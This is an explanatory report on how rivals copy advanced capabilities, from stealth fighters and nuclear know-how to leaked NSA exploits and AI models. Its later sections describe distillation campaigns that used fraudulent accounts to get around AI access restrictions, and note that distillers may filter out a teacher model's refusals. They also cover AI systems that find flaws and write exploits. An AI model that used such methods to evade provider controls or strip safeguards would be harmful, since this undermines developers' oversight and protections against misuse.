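Some of the Gillis' evidence is weaker than it looks. They say China saved only 14 to 20% on the price of each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, give a saving of 16 to 30%. They also compare the J-20 with the F-22 as if China had tried to build the same aircraft. The J-20 is longer, and a fighter meant for long flights over the Pacific might sensibly differ from the American one. They had little information about the rest of the J-20's electronics and used flight-control software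 as a guide to them.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley accepted the Gillis' argument for the most advanced systems but noted that much of what spreads between armed forces, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), an analysis by the American research organisation MITRE, credits most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it also lists the difficulty of copying among the limits of that strategy. In their reply to Farley, The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis stressed that advanced weapons leave little room for error. They wrote that a turbofan with a 0.1% chance of failure is not good enough for a fighter with one engine.

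Since then China has made progress on the points they considered weakest. It has built well over a hundred J-20s and fitted newer ones with improved Chinese engines. It has also introduced a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and two new tailless combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes Chinese avionics as comparable to those of the F-22 and F-35, though still behind them. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or even passed it, citing Pakistan's air battle against India. That battle provides little evidence about stealth, because the Chinese-built fighters Pakistan used were not stealth aircraft.

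This progress suggests that the Gillis were too pessimistic about Chinese engines. It does not refute their main claim that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, and they said explicitly that China was not bound to fail. But they never said how long catching up should take, so their claim is consistent with almost any date. A state copying a modern stealth fighter in, say, five years would be a clear counterexample, and no state has done that.

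*China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis, which concludes that China attributes American success to advanced technology, when it came from using stealth as one part of a combined air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits Horowitz's account of aircraft carriers. China may have solved much of the problem of manufacturing stealth aircraft and still have to work out how to organise its forces to use them.

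### Knowledge that is not in the plans

Part of the Gillis' argument rests on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not contain. An experienced engineer may recognise that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons, for which stolen plans seem most dangerous.

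"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement as well as equations, and that people pass on this judgement mainly by working together. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the judgement would be lost. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in a limited sense. Somebody could still build one, but would have to rediscover much of the craft.

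Even the physicists on the American wartime project underestimated this craft. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had not expected. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test its own bomb.

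Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States later struggled to reproduce one of its own technologies, Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. Engineers eventually found that an impurity in the old ingredients had helped the process work, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes from them would have left it out.

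An American experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one without access to secrets. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment", which was meant to test whether a small country could do the same. By 1967, the physicists had a design that the laboratory considered credible. When they wanted to run a test, they described it to weapons experts, who told them what result to expect.

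The experiment suggests that people without weapons experience can design a basic bomb. It is weaker evidence about building one, because the physicists never had to cast plutonium, shape explosives or run a reactor. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists other things a nuclear programme needs, including fissile material, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A design would meet only one of these needs. Tacit knowledge can spread when people move, so Horowitz expects nuclear weapons to become cheaper to acquire as the number of scientists with nuclear experience grows.

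### What makes a copy fast

With the exception of the missile, the copiers took about as long as the original developers, or longer:

| Weapon | Time the original took | Time the copy or equivalent took |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship (Germany) | About 2 years | 3 to 5 years |
| B-29 bomber (Soviet Union) | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| Plutonium bomb (Soviet Union) | About 3 years | About 4 years |
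| Sidewinder missile (Soviet Union) | About 10 years | About 2 years |
| F-22 fighter (China) | About 20 years | About 20 years |

These are rough counts from the start of serious work to entry into service or, for the bomb, to the first test. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war, which may have made its copying slower than it would have been elsewhere. Even so, copying did not reliably save time, even when it spared the copier expensive mistakes. It also cannot make up for a late start. The Tu-4 entered service five years after the B-29, when both countries were already moving to jets.

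The Sidewinder was the best case for a copier. The Soviet Union had a nearly complete missile, so its engineers could measure each part and see how the parts fitted together. A wreck or a set of drawings gives them less. The F-117 from Serbia could reveal materials and shapes, but not how American workers had kept the surface accurate during production. (A stolen file of AI weights is different in this respect, because anyone can duplicate it exactly.)

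A country that captures an intact weapon still needs an industry that can make the parts its engineers have measured. The ASh-73 engine saved Tupolev years of work, and Krupp's experience with steel did the same for the builders of German battleships. A copier whose industry falls short can sometimes buy what it lacks. Gilli and Gilli describe how Soviet spies obtained information on the quiet propellers of American submarines, which Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make. Export controls can block such purchases only while every supplier obeys them, and in the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that were precise enough.

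Know-how is harder to buy quickly. A good missile engineer could work out most of what the Sidewinder contained by examining it, but examining a jet engine's blades does not reveal how to cast thousands of them without defects. A country copying a weapon can hire people who have done the work, as China did with former employees of Western aerospace companies, or run its own tests until it has learned the same things. Testing is slow, and China spent much of its engine money on it.

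Proof that a weapon works is much easier to get. Before August 1945, Soviet leaders had to consider that the Americans might fail or that the intelligence might be false. After Hiroshima they knew that a bomb was possible, and would have known even without spies. Within two weeks Stalin had given the project a new committee with sweeping powers.

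## What happens when hacking tools leak?

The Soviet Union needed about 900 factories and institutes to copy one bomber design. Copying a computer program requires no manufacturing, and the copy works as well as the original. The hacking tools of intelligence agencies are therefore the closest precedent for a dangerous software capability. They took rare skill to build and the agencies kept them secret, but rivals still obtained several.

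The best-documented tools belonged to what security companies call the Equation Group, widely believed to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). An unknown party calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of them in 2016 and 2017. At least two Chinese groups had copied individual tools before the leak.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let an attacker take over a machine remotely, without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

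The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 with samples of hacking tools and an offer to sell the rest to the highest bidder. In January 2017 they published a list of their folders. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the Israeli security company Check Point, says this list clearly showed that the group had the "Eternal" exploits. Microsoft cancelled its February security update and combined it with March's, which fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had warned Microsoft.

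| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to restore them. It was also a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and each infected machine searched for others and used EternalBlue to break into them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. The spread slowed on the first day because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address he had found in the program. WannaCry checked this address and shut down if it got an answer, which Hutchins did not know when he registered it. The American and British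 governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya started in Ukraine, where the attackers hid it in an update to a popular accounting program. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread inside a company's network using two leaked exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it move from one unpatched computer to fully patched ones, so a company that had updated nearly all of its machines could still lose most of its network.

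### Why the patch did not stop the attacks

Many organisations had still not installed Microsoft's patch when WannaCry began. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), gives several reasons for such delays. Installing an update can interrupt business, and some organisations consider it too expensive. Industrial control systems often need an old version of a program to keep running. If the maker no longer supports that version, it normally publishes no patches for it. Ablon and Bogart call the flaws in such software "immortal".

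Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP when WannaCry began, and made an emergency exception to patch it only after the attack was under way. But unsupported software explains little of the damage. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infections it saw were on Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. Some owners never install the patches they need. Ablon and Bogart cite research that found Conficker, an earlier Windows worm, still on nearly a million machines six years after its discovery.

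The March patch still helped a great deal. Without it, all computers running Windows 7, the most common version at the time, would have had the flaw on the day of the leak, and Microsoft would have had to write a fix while the attacks were under way. The leak saved attackers some work, since they no longer had to study the patch and build an exploit themselves. AI models have since made that task much easier.

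Estimates of the damage differ widely. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that WannaCry and NotPetya each cost billions of dollars, but gives no source. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's damage at hundreds of millions. The usual figure for NotPetya is more than $10 billion, from a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired. Figures for single victims are more reliable, because any worldwide total depends on assumptions about lost business. The shipping company Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million to NotPetya, and Britain's health department estimated that WannaCry had cost the National Health Service £92 million. Not all of NotPetya's damage can be blamed on the leak, because the program also spread with stolen passwords.

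Attackers did not use everything in the collection. Itkin and Cohen found another Windows exploit in it, called EpMo. Nobody seems to have discussed EpMo publicly before 2021, although it had been publicly available on GitHub for almost four years. Microsoft had quietly fixed the flaw in May 2017.

### How Buckeye copied an American exploit

*Buckeye*, by the American security company Symantec, describes an earlier case of reuse. On 31 March 2016, just over a year before the Shadow Brokers published the same kind of tools, the Chinese espionage group Buckeye, also known as APT3, attacked a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group broke in through a Windows flaw that two of the leaked American exploits also used, then installed a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an attacker continued access to a machine.

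Symantec thought Buckeye might have obtained the tools by recording an American attack as it crossed a network, breaking into a poorly secured Equation Group server, or receiving them from an insider. It thought the technical evidence best supported the first explanation. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar was newer than the one the Shadow Brokers released. Buckeye also never used the program that the Equation Group had built to control its tools, so it probably had only a few of them.

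*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), another Check Point study, found more evidence that Buckeye's tool was based on recorded traffic. When two computers share files, they label the connection with numbers that normally change each time, but Buckeye's tool had fixed numbers written into it. It also contained fragments of messages that it never sent, along with text that looked like the names of somebody else's computer and user account. A programmer working from recorded traffic could easily have left these behind.

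Buckeye had also found its own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group had already solved that problem another way, so a group with the American program would not have needed one. The parts of the attack that Buckeye reused also suggest that it did not have that program. DoublePulsar travels across the network to the victim, and Buckeye reused it almost unchanged. The program that carries out the break-in stays on the attacker's computer and sends only messages across the network, and Buckeye wrote its own version of it.

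A Check Point researcher told Dark Reading that two groups were very unlikely to have found exactly the same set of bugs by chance (*Chinese Group Built Advanced Trojan by Reverse Engineering NSA Attack Tool*). Lechtik and Grossman believe that Buckeye recorded the NSA attacking a Chinese machine, though it might have been watching a foreign machine it had hacked. They say they cannot prove either version. A few months earlier, CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, had listed how Buckeye got the tool as unknown. Nobody has published a recording, so capture remains a good but unconfirmed inference.

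### How APT31 cloned another

The evidence of copying is stronger for a second Chinese group, APT31. Itkin and Cohen studied an exploit they call Jian, which gives an intruder who is already on a Windows machine full control of it. The American defence company Lockheed Martin detected the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31, which suggested at the time that Chinese hackers had found the flaw themselves.

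Itkin and Cohen then found the same distinctive code in EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier that was in the Shadow Brokers collection. Both programs contained the same arbitrary choices, which didn't affect whether the exploit worked. One was a pair of East Asian characters that made no sense together to readers of Chinese, Korean or Japanese.

This shows that one group copied the other, and mistakes in Jian suggest that APT31 copied the Equation Group. Jian included code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe shared components with EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000, so the Equation Group had a reason to include this code, but APT31 did not. APT31's programmers had also changed a numbering scheme in one place without changing the code that relied on it, and a message they left in the program named the wrong type of flaw. They seem to have copied a tool they only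 partly understood, and they used it for about two years before anyone caught them.

Jian's date stamps go back to October 2014. A programmer can forge a date stamp, but Microsoft patched the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe, so APT31 cannot have taken EpMe from the public leak. Jian also reproduces details from both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual EpMe files.

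Researchers do not know how APT31 got the Equation Group's files. APT31 may have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, or during one on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. It may also have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. That APT31 used Jian against Americans is also an inference, based on Lockheed Martin having reported Jian.

Both Chinese groups copied much faster and with far fewer resources than the weapon makers of the previous section. If EpMe dates from 2013, APT31 had its own version within about two years. Lechtik and Grossman think Buckeye needed only a fraction of the resources that went into the original. But Buckeye still needed people who could work out undocumented parts of Windows, and few groups have them. The public leak gave finished tools to everyone, including attackers who could not have written them. It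 also led to far more damage than the two groups' copies did. Buckeye and APT31 wanted quiet access to selected targets, so they had good reason to keep their copies secret.

Copies can also stay in use after the group that made them stops work. Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. Someone kept using its exploit tool until at least September 2018. Symantec's newest sample of the tool dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the zero-day that Buckeye found.

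### What others took from Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. After its discovery in June 2010, security companies analyzed it and published their findings, so anyone could study how it worked.

The Stuxnet worm used four zero-day flaws in Windows to spread and take control of machines, and criminals soon adopted some of them. By December 2010, a criminal program called TDL-4 was using one that Microsoft had not yet patched. Another flaw was in the way Windows displays shortcut icons. Microsoft patched it in August 2010, but Kaspersky reported that almost a quarter of the users who encountered any exploit in 2016 encountered one for this flaw.

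The part of Stuxnet that sabotaged the centrifuges spread much less. It targeted particular industrial controllers in a particular arrangement and did nothing to other equipment. Anyone who wanted to damage a power station would have had to learn how that station worked. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 used other programs and methods.

The target of an attack can copy the idea behind it without capturing any code, and a patch does not prevent this. Iran may have done so in 2012. According to a 2013 NSA document that The Intercept later published, an attack on Iran's oil industry in April 2012 destroyed data. That August, attackers whom the NSA identified as Iranian wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. The NSA concluded that Iran could learn from what others did to it.

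### How often do others find the same flaw?

A rival can also find the same flaw on its own. The American government has to consider this when it decides whether to keep a zero-day for its own use or tell the software's maker. If others will probably find the flaw soon, keeping it secret exposes the public for little benefit.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that one private group of developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. Over the whole period, other people found and disclosed about 40% of them. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of its stock an agency would lose if it regularly discarded exploits that had become public. If it checked once a year, it would lose 5.76% in the median year. If it checked every 90 days, it would lose 0.87% each time. The yearly losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. An exploit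 lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only about 3% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

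The difference would matter a great deal to an agency with a large stock of zero-days. If the rates held steady, the agency would lose about a quarter of them in five years at RAND's rate and about half at Herr and colleagues' rate. But the two studies measured different things.

Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from specialists who searched for flaws that governments might want to use. One researcher advised looking in the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to examine, because other people avoid them. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to get them fixed. Many of these people search the same popular products for rewards, and some use the same tools. Herr and colleagues also counted flaws that both Google's automatic testing system and an outsider had found. For these reasons, overlap should be higher in their data than in Ablon and Bogart's.

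The two studies also recorded rediscoveries of the same flaw differently. Herr and colleagues could detect a rediscovery only if the second person reported the flaw before it became public, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. They therefore missed later rediscoveries, so their figure could be too low even for the flaws they studied. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years, but recorded another party's discovery only if it became public.

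Herr and colleagues had to correct their figures. Naked Security reported from the first version of their paper that between 15% and 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. They then checked the Chrome records by hand and removed duplicates that had come from the same person or from Google's automatic system alone. In the revised version, they also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

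Neither study measured how often two intelligence services secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about this kind of overlap. Ablon and Bogart think it could be higher than their figure, because such services may search for similar flaws in similar ways. It could also be lower, because a service with a few good exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. Their method would have counted the flaw Buckeye exploited as still secret throughout 2016, although at least two parties were using it.

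An exploit can be stolen even if other people are unlikely to find the flaw it uses. Perhaps hardly anyone else would have found the flaw behind EternalBlue, but the NSA still lost control of the exploit when somebody took it.

Both studies use data from 2017 or earlier, so neither can show how AI has changed the rate of rediscovery, which has probably risen. Ablon and Bogart observe that researchers who use the same techniques can find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues say that rediscovery becomes more likely when a search tool is widely available, and thousands of people can now run the same few models on the same code. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, separate searches might still find different ones. But the average life of 6.9 years reflected how long human researchers took to look in the right place. An agency should not count on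 flaws staying hidden that long now that Mythos Preview has found one that people had missed in OpenBSD for 27 years.

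## How do rivals rebuild an AI capability from outside?

The groups that copied the Equation Group's tools had some of the original material, either files or recorded traffic. A company competing with a closed AI model lacks the model's weights and training code, but it can read what the developer publishes, hire people who worked on the model and, if it can get an account, ask the model questions. It can then train its own model towards the same goal or train it on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Many companies seem to do both, so outsiders often cannot tell how much of a rival's progress came from each method.

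### Training towards a known goal

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to reason. But OpenAI kept the method's details secret and showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

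Competitors now knew that the goal was reachable and roughly what kind of training would achieve it, but they had to guess the rest. Some outsiders thought o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, and others thought OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well.

DeepSeek succeeded with something simpler. It started from V3, its own general model, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward *r*. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its score relative to the group:

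score = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer is scored by how many standard deviations it is from the average, so the right answers score +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. With this training alone, an early version went from 15.6% to 71% on the same exam. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began the final model, R1, by training it on a few thousand readable examples. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, and reported a score of 79.8%, about the same as the version of o1 then on sale.

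Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar recipe within days, also without tree search or a step-by-step grader. This suggests the recipe was not very hard to find for a team that had a strong general model and knew the goal was reachable. DeepSeek's paper then made the recipe easier for everyone else to reproduce.

DeepSeek may not have developed R1 entirely independently, though. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it trained on contained text from OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately add any.

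Researchers who change jobs bring their new employers know-how that papers leave out. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

A competitor can also train a model for one skill, such as writing exploits. Anthropic says it did not do this, but DeepSeek's training method suits the task because a program can check whether an exploit worked. A developer with a weaker general model might therefore get further by training on exploits than Anthropic's experience suggests.

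It is hard to tell how much an announcement speeds up a rival that is already close. SC Media reports that by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. OpenAI had probably been working on GPT-5.6 or its predecessors well before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and might have reached the same score without the announcement.

### China's version of Mythos

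The most prominent Chinese response to Mythos came from 360 Security Technology, a large cybersecurity company. On 24 June 2026, its founder Zhou Hongyi presented Tulongfeng, a tool that searches for software flaws, and called it "China's version of Mythos". According to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Zhou said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable.

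The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou also compared Mythos to nuclear weapons and said China needed an equivalent deterrent. He cited Washington's June order suspending exports of Fable 5, a less powerful version of Mythos, as proof that it wanted a monopoly. The US government later lifted the order. Chinese officials were also privately worried about Mythos and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Restricting access may have slowed Chinese companies, but it also gave them a stronger reason to build their own tools.

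Zhou had wanted such a tool long before Mythos. it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* quotes him saying in 2018 that whoever masters automated flaw discovery has the advantage in both attack and defence. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reports that by April 2026, 360 was already claiming that AI had helped it find close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* adds that the total included flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Mythos may have given 360 a reason to hurry and a useful comparison for its marketing, but 360 had begun this work before April.

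In June, 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and The Decoder notes that nobody can check Zhou's claims without independent tests. Outsiders may also have to wait for details of the flaws, because Chinese law requires companies to report them to the authorities before making them public. Even a verified count would not show that Tulongfeng matches Mythos Preview, whose larger advance was in writing exploits.

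Zhou himself estimated that Chinese models are 20 to 30% behind in basic capability. He said 360 makes up for this with agents, which combine models with databases of known flaws, automated tools and the company's security expertise.

Tests by the American security company Semgrep suggest that this approach can help a lot with finding flaws. Semgrep looked for a common flaw in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to open a particular record. It scored models on F1, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard programming tool, scored at most 37%. When Semgrep's own software listed the places worth checking and directed the model to them, Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one dataset, and the company has an interest in showing that its software matters.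 Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits.

A system like Tulongfeng could therefore plausibly come close to Mythos in finding flaws while staying well behind in exploiting them. That would help with the defensive half of Zhou's problem, since China can patch a flaw in its own software without being able to exploit it, but it would help less with deterrence.

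The Japanese company Sakana AI also combines several models in its Fugu Ultra system, which switches to another model when a government restricts one. Sakana itself claims that Fugu Ultra matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model, the teacher, first sends it many questions that call for the desired skill. The developer then filters the answers, for example by running code and discarding what fails. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

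Reuters describes a small example in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The training works one word at a time. (Models actually use tokens, which can be parts of words.) At each point in an answer, a language model gives every possible next word *w* a probability. Call the teacher's probability T(*w*) and the student's S(*w*). If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it adjusts the student to minimise

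loss = −Σ T(*w*) log S(*w*)

where the sum covers every possible next word. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer sees only the teacher's text, it knows only the word *u* that the teacher actually wrote, and minimises

loss = −log S(*u*)

In both cases it adds up the losses over all positions in all answers.

Suppose the teacher and student models are explaining a bug and have reached "The mistake is probably in the …". Only three words could come next, and the teacher writes "loop". The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the first adjustment to the student's score for each word, calculated as the target probability minus the student's current probability.

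| Next word | Teacher | Student | Adjustment if the developer sees probabilities | Adjustment if it sees only "loop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| index | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| import | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The student underrates "index". Training on the teacher's probabilities corrects this, but training on its text alone makes the error worse. It also pushes the student towards complete certainty about "loop", although the teacher is not certain. The developer can reduce the problem by asking again. If the teacher answers ten times and writes "loop" seven times, "index" twice and "import" once, the average adjustment is exactly the one in the fourth column. Text therefore gives the developer the same information as the probabilities, but only over many more answers. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, or the probabilities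 of the few most likely words.

Reasoning text is especially valuable to a distiller. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the working contains hundreds of steps for the student model to learn from. This is one reason developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

Distillation works well for skills that the questions cover thoroughly and the student can nearly manage already. DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for smaller models, with about 800,000 examples. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the olympiad qualifier. The same starting model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead, so at this size learning from a strong teacher worked much better than practising alone.

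Distillation works less well for broad knowledge. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and pleased human raters. But the models improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover, and were often wrong about facts. Distillation also does not reveal how the developer made the teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave companies waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

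Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's protections against misuse. Losing them seems likely if the distiller filters out the teacher's refusals, although the distiller could still add its own safeguards.

### What American companies allege

Distillation is legal and common. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, often through false accounts.

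Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said the three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude, which it does not offer in China, and had focused on coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that this campaign used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and had raised its figure for Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

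| Company | When Anthropic made the accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. If both figures are right, the average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period to 1.6 million in the second.

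Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not include the underlying records in its February post, so outsiders cannot verify most of this.

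The counts are also a poor guide to how much a company gained. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the February total, but 150,000 well-chosen answers could still teach a model a useful skill. In some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning rather than examples to imitate.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, makes broader accusations against six companies. It describes distillation as the core of their AI development and the Chinese government as probably aware of it. But its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. According to the report, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out in August and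 September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the report gives.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026), while Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was standard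 practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. None of this makes the accusations false, and Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

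Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have come as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The amounts of text support the second view. The agencies put the total for all six companies in the billions of tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on almost 15 trillion. Distilled text can be far more useful per token, especially late in training, but a company first needs a good model to train with it.

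### Can a student beat its teacher?

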